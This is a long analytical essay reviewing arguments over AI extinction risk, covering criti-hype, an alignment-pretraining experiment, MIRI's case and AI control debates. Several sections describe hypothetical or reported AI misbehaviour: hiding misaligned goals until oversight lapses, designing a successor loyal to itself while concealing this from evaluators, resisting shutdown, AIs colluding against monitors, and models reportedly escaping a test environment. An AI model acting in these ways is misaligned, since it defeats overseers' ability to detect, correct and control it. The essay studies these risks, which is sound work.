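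This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, though five headlines are far less exposure than the weeks of coverage in September 2026. The experiments are less informative about the competition that Richards and colleagues describe, because a participant can give every harm a high rating, while a parliament that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the tendency to treat AI as human, also concludes that the result doesn't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Finding out would require following budgets and legislative timetables over several years.

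### Whether the warnings serve the AI industry

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to extinction warnings in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). In his account, the warnings imply that a machine able to end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so investors and governments should put enormous sums into it. O'Connell makes much the same point about the sector's need for capital.

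Seymour accepts that the people who give these warnings believe them. He argues that their belief helps the industry, because it gives conscientious people a reason to build the technology before someone worse does. History partly supports him. Fear of extinction was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

Other critics see a more deliberate strategy. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a meeting in December 1953, where American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies avoid regulation differently, by flooding public debate with possible future dangers. Bender made a similar accusation to the BBC in May 2026, saying that companies direct the public's attention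 elsewhere and hope it will overlook "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) argues that system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they trained and tested a model and what went wrong, serve as free advertising. Companies publish them voluntarily, although they look like the compulsory safety warnings on medicines. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behaviour, which the writer Yuval Noah Harari has retold, but left out the prompts and human help that had made the behaviour possible. The omission is a serious fault in a safety document, because readers can't judge how dangerous a model is without knowing how much help it had.

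Ball is more concerned with who gets believed. He was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where the extinction estimates of September 2026 came from, and seemed to assume that the people who make AI must know best. He blames the industry's years of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, along with the idea that technical progress is unstoppable. He has a point about expertise, because a researcher may know a great deal about how to train a model and very little about how armies, governments or markets would respond to it, and an estimate of the chance of extinction depends on both.

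The claim that extinction talk has made the industry richer is harder to establish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument premise by premise and questions the causal claim in each. Investment and fear of extinction did rise together, but the paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the prospect of faster development then caused the fear. Frightening the public can also be bad for business, so an industry that used fear purely as advertising would be taking a large risk. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) describes a bill, announced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI research in the United States.

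Many of the people who warn of extinction have no AI product to sell. Turing and Good raised the problem decades before there was an AI industry to profit from it. The more than 350 people who signed the 2023 extinction statement included academics as well as company heads. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google that year to speak more freely about the dangers, and in September 2026 he called an estimate of more than 10% within a decade "not unreasonable". Some of these people gain attention or sell books, but that is a much weaker incentive than a stake in an AI company. Commercial motives can also favour reassurance. One of Richards's co-authors on the Noema essay is a vice president at Google, which would be unlikely to welcome the tight controls that a belief in extinction might bring. That doesn't make the essay wrong, and critics should judge the extinction warning by the same standard.

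A speaker's motive matters when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. If an AI company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, a listener who had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% should still put it at 5% after hearing the warning. A commercial motive can therefore cancel out the evidence that a warning would otherwise provide, but it is not evidence of safety. It also doesn't affect evidence that outsiders can check for themselves, such as the results of published experiments.

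Showing that the warning is false requires addressing its content, which Seymour tries to do. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. Researchers may speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict what it will do, but he thinks the extinction story depends on treating this figure of speech as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. But the danger depends on how a system behaves. A chess program doesn't want anything, yet a player can predict its moves better by assuming that it will try to win. If an AI agent reliably took steps to avoid being switched off, its operators would have a problem whatever they thought about its inner life. Seymour's point about language can't establish whether advanced systems will behave that way, which has to be tested by experiment.

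The charge that talk of extinction is industry marketing also risks fitting anything the companies say. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. A writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute saw even this as an attempt to manufacture public trust. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the difficulty for the companies. If they promise that AI will transform people's lives, many people look at their own experience and wonder why there is so much excitement. If they describe a vastly more powerful AI to come, people ask why they are racing to build it. Some of this suspicion is justified, but the companies' statements can't be evidence for the charge if every possible statement would count as marketing.

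In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the industry's frightening talk "doom trolling". He wants AI companies to act like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain the benefits, justify the costs and affirm that they don't intend to cause existential damage. That might make public debate calmer, but an assurance about intentions does little to prevent misalignment, which by definition nobody intends. Amodei, in an August 2026 comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, thought critics should spend less time on messaging and more on the fact that companies, including his own, had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

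*My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* argues that the bitter quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms hides a more important division, between those who want to make AI more profitable and those who want to make it more human. On that view, people who distrust AI companies have a reason to take warnings of extinction seriously, because a company that puts profit first is less likely to be careful with a dangerous product.

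### Fear and fatalism

People who think disaster is certain have little reason to try to prevent it, which is why Amodei calls doomerism self-fulfilling. Climate campaigners face the same problem, and have long argued over whether frightening messages move people to act or demoralise them. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested the question as part of an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries.

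The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions. Participants then answered questions about their belief in climate change, their support for policies such as higher carbon taxes, and their willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could choose to complete up to eight pages of a laborious task in which they picked out certain numbers. The researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

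The gloomy messages raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. They did not lower average support for climate policy, but they appeared to lower it among people whose initial belief in climate change was weak or moderate. They also reduced the number of trees people earned.

The fall in tree planting may be due to the length of the exercises rather than to fatalism. The exercises that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, and people who have spent more time on a survey may have less patience for extra work. One of them asked participants to write a letter that a child would read in the future about what they were doing for the climate. It increased support for climate policy by 2.6%, more than any other exercise, so despair is unlikely to explain why it reduced planting. After adjusting for time, however, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that some exercises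 still reduced planting, and they list a sense of futility among the possible reasons.

The most useful lesson for AI is probably that a frightening post may be shared widely without making anyone more willing to do something difficult. The result for people with weak beliefs could matter more for AI than for climate change. Belief in climate change averaged about 86 on a 100-point scale in this sample, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential harm from AI much less likely than everyday harm. An extinction warning about AI might therefore reach a more sceptical audience, some of whom might react against it.

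The tree-planting result is harder to apply to AI. Few people can do anything privately to make AI safer, so their votes and political demands matter more than their willingness to do tedious tasks. Climate campaigners can also offer remedies that most experts endorse, such as clean power, whereas experts disagree about what would make a superintelligent system safe. That could make AI warnings more demoralising than climate ones. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in their second experiment, but their article evaluates only the distraction hypothesis. The climate study therefore makes the fatalism charge plausible without showing that it is true of AI. It also matters whether people are told that the danger is serious but governments could reduce it, or that nothing can be done.

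### AI trained on stories about hostile AI

Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers and technical papers on how AI might deceive its makers. When a developer asks a model to act as an AI assistant, the model may draw on this material to predict what an assistant would do. Researchers call the misbehavior that could result "self-fulfilling misalignment". If the effect is real, people who write about the dangers of AI are adding to them, even if they mean well.

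In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI misbehaved in one model's synthetic documents and behaved well in the other's.

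The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with a choice of two actions. In one scenario, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The remaining 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect would spread to new situations.

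| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices in the other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. It doesn't show how much of this is due to extinction warnings, because the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening discussion. Adding more stories of misbehaviour had a modest effect, and none on scenarios without matching documents.

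Developers normally give a newly trained model further training to turn it into a useful and safe assistant. Oddly, after a simple version of this, the model that had learned from extra stories of misbehaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had learned from ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added the stories in a different way, however, the harm could last through the further training. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

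The experiment used small models, far less capable than the leading systems of 2026, and answering a question with two options is very different from acting in the world. Leading companies also do much more training after the initial stage, which might weaken or remove the effect. The experiment does show that the mechanism is possible, but this does little to support critics such as Seymour, because anyone who worries that stories could make a model hostile has already accepted that a model can become misaligned.

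The results also don't strongly support silence about the danger. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and many of the good examples had to discuss the danger because they described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. Developers can add such documents near the end of a model's initial training, though this lowers average scores on tests of general ability by about two percentage points. They already choose the training data, and it would be much easier for them to change the mixture than for everyone else to stop writing about hostile machines.

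## Why existential-risk researchers reject planning on survival

Objections to how people talk about extinction don't settle whether the danger is real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, think disaster is close to certain on the present course. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*). In an essay, MIRI reports that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

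Many people who worry about extinction are much less certain. Häggström thinks AI could wipe out humanity by the early 2030s, but complains that even some science professors hear "there is a risk" as "it will happen". The case against planning on survival requires only that there is a risk, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn. A reader can therefore reject the 90% figure and still accept the case.

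### AI that improves AI

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It expects that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will do things people now think AI cannot do.

This is Good's "intelligence explosion" set inside an AI company, whose researchers use each model to help build the next. The company uses the models itself, so progress doesn't depend on hospitals, courts or factories adopting them. Its staff are unusually skilled with AI and face few regulations. If this is right, slow diffusion limits how fast AI changes the economy but not how fast it becomes dangerous. Apart from the AI companies, the only early adopters that matter much to the *AI 2027* scenario are governments and armed forces, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave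 armed forces out of their analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so they expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast. In its view, the important question is whether years or decades separate AI that helps researchers from AI that far surpasses them.

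A stronger answer from the normal-technology view is that AI needs real-world experience, which kept self-driving cars in development for over two decades. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and concludes that the delay came from how much data the software needed, which better software could reduce. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles objected in the comments that learners turn the handlebars in a counterintuitive way without being taught, which suggests that evolution supplied much of the skill in advance. If so, how quickly a teenager learns is a poor guide to how quickly a machine could.

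Clinical trials, which Narayanan also cites, take years no matter how fast an AI learns. But such delays offer little protection, because a system trying to gain power might need only to break into computers and influence people, and neither requires a long experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than trained people at some of the tasks that matter most, such as persuasion and political forecasting. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why today's best human performance should be the limit. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get, but by 2010 researchers had identified individual "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with software tools later outperformed them.

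A different problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred comparison, between AI alone and people with AI to help them, is that people with AI are a safeguard only while the people contribute something. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (May 2026), describes how people stopped contributing in chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By the blogger's account, the human partner stopped adding anything around 2013. Chess has no hidden information and little chance, so politics may be different.

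The argument doesn't strictly need superintelligence. The AI Futures Project notes that even if AI only ever matched the most capable humans, companies could copy it at will and run it at many times the speed of human thought. The project's dates may also have been too late. Mowshowitz (*AI #195*, November 2026) thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added that they might not.

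### A system that behaves well until it no longer needs to

The second argument concerns what such systems would do. MIRI thinks solving a problem over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so it expects a superintelligence to pursue goals. AI companies are also building goal-directed systems on purpose because they are useful to customers.

*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critical review of the book, restates the argument, which doesn't require malice: rapid self-improvement would warp whatever values developers had tried to give the system, and keeping humans alive would not be the most efficient way to achieve whatever goals it ended up with.

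Developers retrain or shut down AI systems that misbehave. If a system had acquired the wrong goal, could plan, and knew how its developers work, misbehaving early would defeat its goal, whatever that was. Its best plan would be to act as the developers wish until they could no longer intervene. A well-aligned system would also act as they wish, so both would pass the same tests, and passing them would be little evidence of which one the developers had built. Yudkowsky and Soares have no confidence that developers could tell the difference by other means. They title their chapter on the companies' alignment work "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the *Resources for Chapter 11* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

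Narayanan and Kapoor answer that owners would try a system on small tasks before giving it authority, that developers can examine its internal workings, and that people can withhold dangerous amounts of power from it. The AI Futures Project disputes the first point by citing an incident from July 2025, when the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The incident shows that a company with a huge audience may skip the small tests Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. It is not evidence of hidden goals, because Grok deceived nobody.

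The two sides are closer on withholding power. The AI Futures Project thinks that controls such as monitoring and restricted access will work on systems near the human level and could buy time to find something better. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it expects these controls to fail against much more capable systems, and compares the two cases to office security and espionage. An office can assume that its attackers have limited resources and that its spam filter isn't helping them. An intelligence agency faces a hostile state and has to worry that its own officers are working for the enemy, so it cares about their loyalty as well as its locks. For AI, the equivalent of loyalty is alignment. Using one AI to guard against another would still require alignment, because two misaligned systems might cooperate.

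Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book think it leaves too much unproven. A December 2025 Lawfare review lists three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own critics accuse their work of endangering the world, wrote that the book's title would lead a reader to expect a book full of evidence.

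The argument about deception is especially open to this complaint, because its supporters can explain away any amount of good behaviour. But other evidence could count against it. Developers can look for hidden plans inside a model and compare how it acts when it appears to be under observation with how it acts when it does not. If improving inspection methods kept finding nothing in increasingly capable systems, the argument would be much weaker.

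### No second attempt

In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky contrasts ordinary science, which allows "unlimited retries", with a problem that people have to solve "on the first critical try". The AI Futures Project likewise wants society to prepare for a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

Even if weaker systems fail first and people learn from those failures, the lessons may not carry over to stronger systems. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that there is a gap between failures that people can observe and learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer". Methods that people developed before that point have to work after it, even if progress is perfectly smooth. Imagine a company that finds and corrects faults in ten successive models. It has learned a great deal,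 but only from models it could switch off, and it might not be able to switch off the eleventh.

How much the earlier lessons help depends partly on how long the warning period lasts. One commenter on *The Problem*, the MIRI essay, thinks an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent. Applied to MIRI's figure of 90%, that reduction would still leave a 30% chance of disaster. The three years would also give people something to do besides campaigning for a halt, because their work in that time could save many lives.

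Narayanan and Kapoor would rather wait for better information. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, and they expect society to be better able to prepare for very advanced AI once the intermediate stage has arrived. The AI Futures Project compares this attitude to a debate early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread, and "base-raters", who thought very bad scenarios were unlikely because the world usually doesn't change quickly. Base-raters are often right, but in this case they were wrong, and waiting for certainty would have used up the time when preparation was most useful.

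One pandemic doesn't show that alarm is usually justified, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues that people who are very unsure whether something is safe shouldn't act as if they were sure it is, which is hard to dispute. But the lack of a second attempt shows only how bad a mistake would be, so the probability of making one has to be estimated from other evidence.

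### Four reasons why humanity might survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that if an AI catastrophe never occurs, something will have prevented it. They therefore ask sceptics for a survival story, an explanation of why advanced AI would not destroy humanity. Sceptics usually criticise particular accounts of how AI would destroy humanity as speculative, but the three philosophers find that survival stories are speculative too.

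Cappelen and colleagues begin with the premises that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first would be false if a technical barrier or a ban stopped AI from becoming that powerful. The second would be false if powerful systems had goals that spared people, or if people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The last column of the table lists the policies Cappelen and colleagues propose.

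| Why humanity survives | What living in that world would involve | What it asks of policy |
|---|---|---|
| The science proves too hard | AI stays too weak to threaten humanity, and ordinary harms remain | Reduce accidents, misinformation and people's loss of skills |
| Governments ban the research | Officials police laboratories and probably computer chips, and people forgo what stronger AI could have done for them | Turn AI accidents into support for a ban |
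| AI systems' goals spare people | People share the world with systems more powerful than themselves | Fund alignment research, treat AI systems well and perhaps give them rights |
| People detect and disable dangerous systems | Dangerous systems keep appearing, and people have to watch them indefinitely | Fund tools for monitoring and shutdown |

People could plan as if the danger had never existed only in the first of these worlds. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this world will come about, given the talent and money going into AI research. The barrier would also have to stop AI at a low level of capability, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy might be enough to threaten humanity. The progress of 2026 makes such an early limit less plausible.

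A ban faces a collective action problem because whoever builds the most powerful AI gets most of the reward, while everybody shares the risk. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade governments to act together. In one of their examples, a safety system in 2030 stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same protection and destroys humanity. Preventing one accident can therefore make a worse one more likely, so people who hope for a ban may prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents over laws that require a licence in advance.

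Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean people should let any particular accident happen. The accident might not lead to a ban. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and no government has responded by banning them. Even if the accident did lead to a ban, its victims would still suffer.

Survival through AI's own goals is harder than it sounds, even though it would require only that the systems be indifferent to humanity, not love it. Suppose a company built a superintelligence that cared only about space and immediately left Earth. The company would have nothing to sell, so it would build another that stayed. Systems that stayed would compete with people for energy and materials, and might resist human attempts to control them.

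This world could also be one that few people would choose. Cappelen and colleagues count it as survival if AI takes political control of the world but leaves people plenty of freedom in their private lives. If that loss of control were permanent, it would still be an AI catastrophe.

Detection and shutdown would have to work for the next few thousand years, the period Cappelen and colleagues are asking about. If monitoring carried a 0.1% risk of fatal failure each year, the total risk would be about 1% over a decade but 63% over a thousand years. They also expect the danger to rise and fall, because new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone has worked out how to control them. And if a system proved perfectly safe, developers would be tempted to make it more powerful until it was no longer safe.

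Narayanan and Kapoor's position doesn't fit neatly into any row. They accept that capabilities will keep growing, reject drastic limits on research and expect little from alignment. They come closest to the last row, but their plan depends less on spotting bad intentions, because a system's goals matter much less if it never has access to anything it could use to cause a catastrophe. Their position may be worth adding as a fifth survival story.

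Häggström's version lists three ways catastrophe could be avoided: a technical obstacle, easy alignment and an effective moratorium. He also allows for combinations, such as an obstacle that delays superintelligence until 2070 and so gives researchers time to solve alignment. He argues that anyone who opposes a moratorium is implicitly betting on one of the other two, and he asks opponents to say how likely they think each is. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that they are betting on control, which his list omits, but his request for estimates is still reasonable.

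The phrase "if no catastrophe comes" therefore covers several very different futures. A government deciding how to retrain accountants would want to know whether AI progress will stall, be halted by law or continue without limit. Under a ban, accountants might work for decades with tools much like today's. If very powerful AI arrived and happened to be friendly, people might have no accounting left to do.

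### The arithmetic of survival

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four survival stories as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough. They compare them to four coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on, and four tails mean destruction. Let s₁ be the chance that the first layer works, s₂ the chance that the second works if the first has failed, and so on. Then:

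P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

With four chances of survival, each 0.5, the risk that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each chance is 0.2, the risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk for five imaginary people.

| Imaginary person | Technical barrier | Ban | AI goals | Detection | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
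| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

They reject the strong optimist's figures as unreasonable given the difficulties each story faces, and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives a barrier or a ban a combined 80% chance of working still leaves a 20% chance that humanity will face extremely powerful AI. To get the total risk below 5%, they would need to be more than 75% confident that the AI's goals or detection would then save humanity.

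The same arithmetic is awkward for extreme pessimists, because it requires them to be very confident that several separate protections will each fail. MIRI's figure of 90% assumes that governments don't intervene, which rules out a ban. If the other three layers were equally likely to work, each could have at most about a 3.5% chance of working. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the failures wouldn't be separate, because a system far more intelligent than people would defeat several protections for the same reason.

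Shared causes of failure can make a large difference to the risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to keep safe, and each layer works 80% of the time if it is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. On average, each layer has a 50% chance of working, and treating the four layers as independent gives a risk of 6%. But the actual risk is the average of 0.2% in the easy case and 41% in the hard case, which is about 21%. The formula can handle this, because the chance entered for each layer is meant to assume that the earlier layers have failed. The correct chances of each layer working would be 50%, 32%, 24% and 21%, since every failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. People who simply write down four plausible numbers will probably miss this.

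The failure of one layer can also be a sign that the others will hold. Governments might fail to ban AI because it had behaved well for years, and the missing ban would then be mildly good news about the remaining layers.

Another difficulty is that the answer depends on how many layers the analyst lists. Someone who has no idea and enters 0.5 for each layer will get 12.5% with three layers, 6.25% with four and about 3% with five. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add a row for other survival stories but leave it out of their calculations.

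The most important gap in arguments for extinction may be their failure to explain why people could not recover. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki argue that explaining how a disaster starts is not enough to explain extinction. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some might adapt or rebuild, so an argument for extinction has to show why all of them would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability, and they warn against multiplying general factors such as capability and autonomy into a single risk, because different routes to disaster depend on different things and blocking one may leave the others open.

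For these reasons the product is a poor estimate of the risk, and the 5% figure deserves little weight on its own. The method is more useful for finding where two people disagree. A moderate optimist and a believer in a ban may both say they are "worried about AI", but the table shows they differ most over whether the science will prove too hard.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

The argument reached a much larger public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said the companies were not acting responsibly. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote, adding that senior people tone down their fears in public.

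Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced systems, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

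These were personal judgements, and none of the three explained in those posts how AI would cause extinction. Axios called the warnings impossible to validate but thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. It also said the three were not describing an immediate threat. They feared what would follow once AI could improve itself, so their estimates depend heavily on the first argument above.

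Coxon's conduct makes it harder to accuse him of salesmanship. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. A commentary in Fortune (2026) gave him credit for this but complained that he had left the most essential question unanswered. He appealed mainly to other researchers, urging them to consider calling for different conditions instead of staying quiet.

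In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they signed it after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. This is a small example of the route that Cappelen and colleagues describe, in which an accident builds support for limits, although the letter's request falls far short of a ban.

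On 8 October Yoshua Bengio went further and urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Hubinger agrees about the danger but has decided to stay. Someone who expects the companies to build superintelligence anyway may want careful people inside them, while someone who thinks their work speeds the companies up will want them to leave.

### Where the two camps agree

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement published ten months before Coxon resigned, lists 11 points on which the two sides agree. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

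The five authors' most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in that case their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

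The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They don't think a company can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because they believe a system would need long experience of the world to develop it.

Both sides may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. They all expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025 and that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently. The proofs of 2026 have already contradicted the second expectation, at least in mathematics.

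Kapoor and colleagues agree that alignment remains unsolved, that tests will miss some misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep current AI from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it would lead to superintelligence.

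The remaining policy dispute is mostly about what to do if these measures aren't enough. *AI 2027* argues that solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI because every other form of control can be expected to fail as systems become more superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as helpful but put more trust in other controls. A government could adopt everything on the joint list without deciding who is right, but it would have to decide before letting a company build a system that those controls might not contain.

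## The view that harm can build up without a single disaster

Most warnings of extinction, and most replies to them, concern what one extremely capable system might do. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, the idea that a sudden, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

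If she is right, no clear line separates disruption from catastrophe, and this changes the dispute over present harms. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". On the accumulative hypothesis, the harms that worry Gebru could be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears.

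### How a society becomes fragile

Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through connected parts, and its effects feed back on each other and grow until the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly. For example, one failed power station can overload others and bring down a grid. Her political example is a government that increases AI surveillance, meets resistance from citizens and responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

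She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Criminals hack smart refrigerators and other household devices, identity theft is widespread, and convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Society survives this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

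The damage a shock does depends on the condition of the society it hits. Suppose an attack cuts off a country's electricity for a week. In a healthy country, people believe the government when it says the water is safe, most households can afford a week without pay, and neighbouring states send engineers. In a country where nobody trusts announcements, few people have savings and the neighbours are hostile, the same attack could lead to hoarding, violence and a much longer blackout, mostly because of these existing weaknesses.

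Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but societies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki's objection to arguments for extinction, that survivors might rebuild, also applies here. Kasirzadeh's account explains well how smaller harms could make a disaster much worse, but gives less reason to think the damage would last forever.

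### How people could lose influence without a crash

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because machines become cheaper or better than they are in almost every role, including worker, adviser, artist and companion. This doesn't require a collapse, or even an AI system that seeks power. As *Who's in Charge?* (2026) summarises the argument, when people become less central to the economy and culture, they also become less able to keep both in line with human values.

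The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because those workers have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials willing to carry out orders. Culture is under a similar constraint, because a creed that stopped its followers from working or staying alive would lose out to others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise critical post, describes this as one of the argument's best points. If machines did the work, that constraint would disappear.

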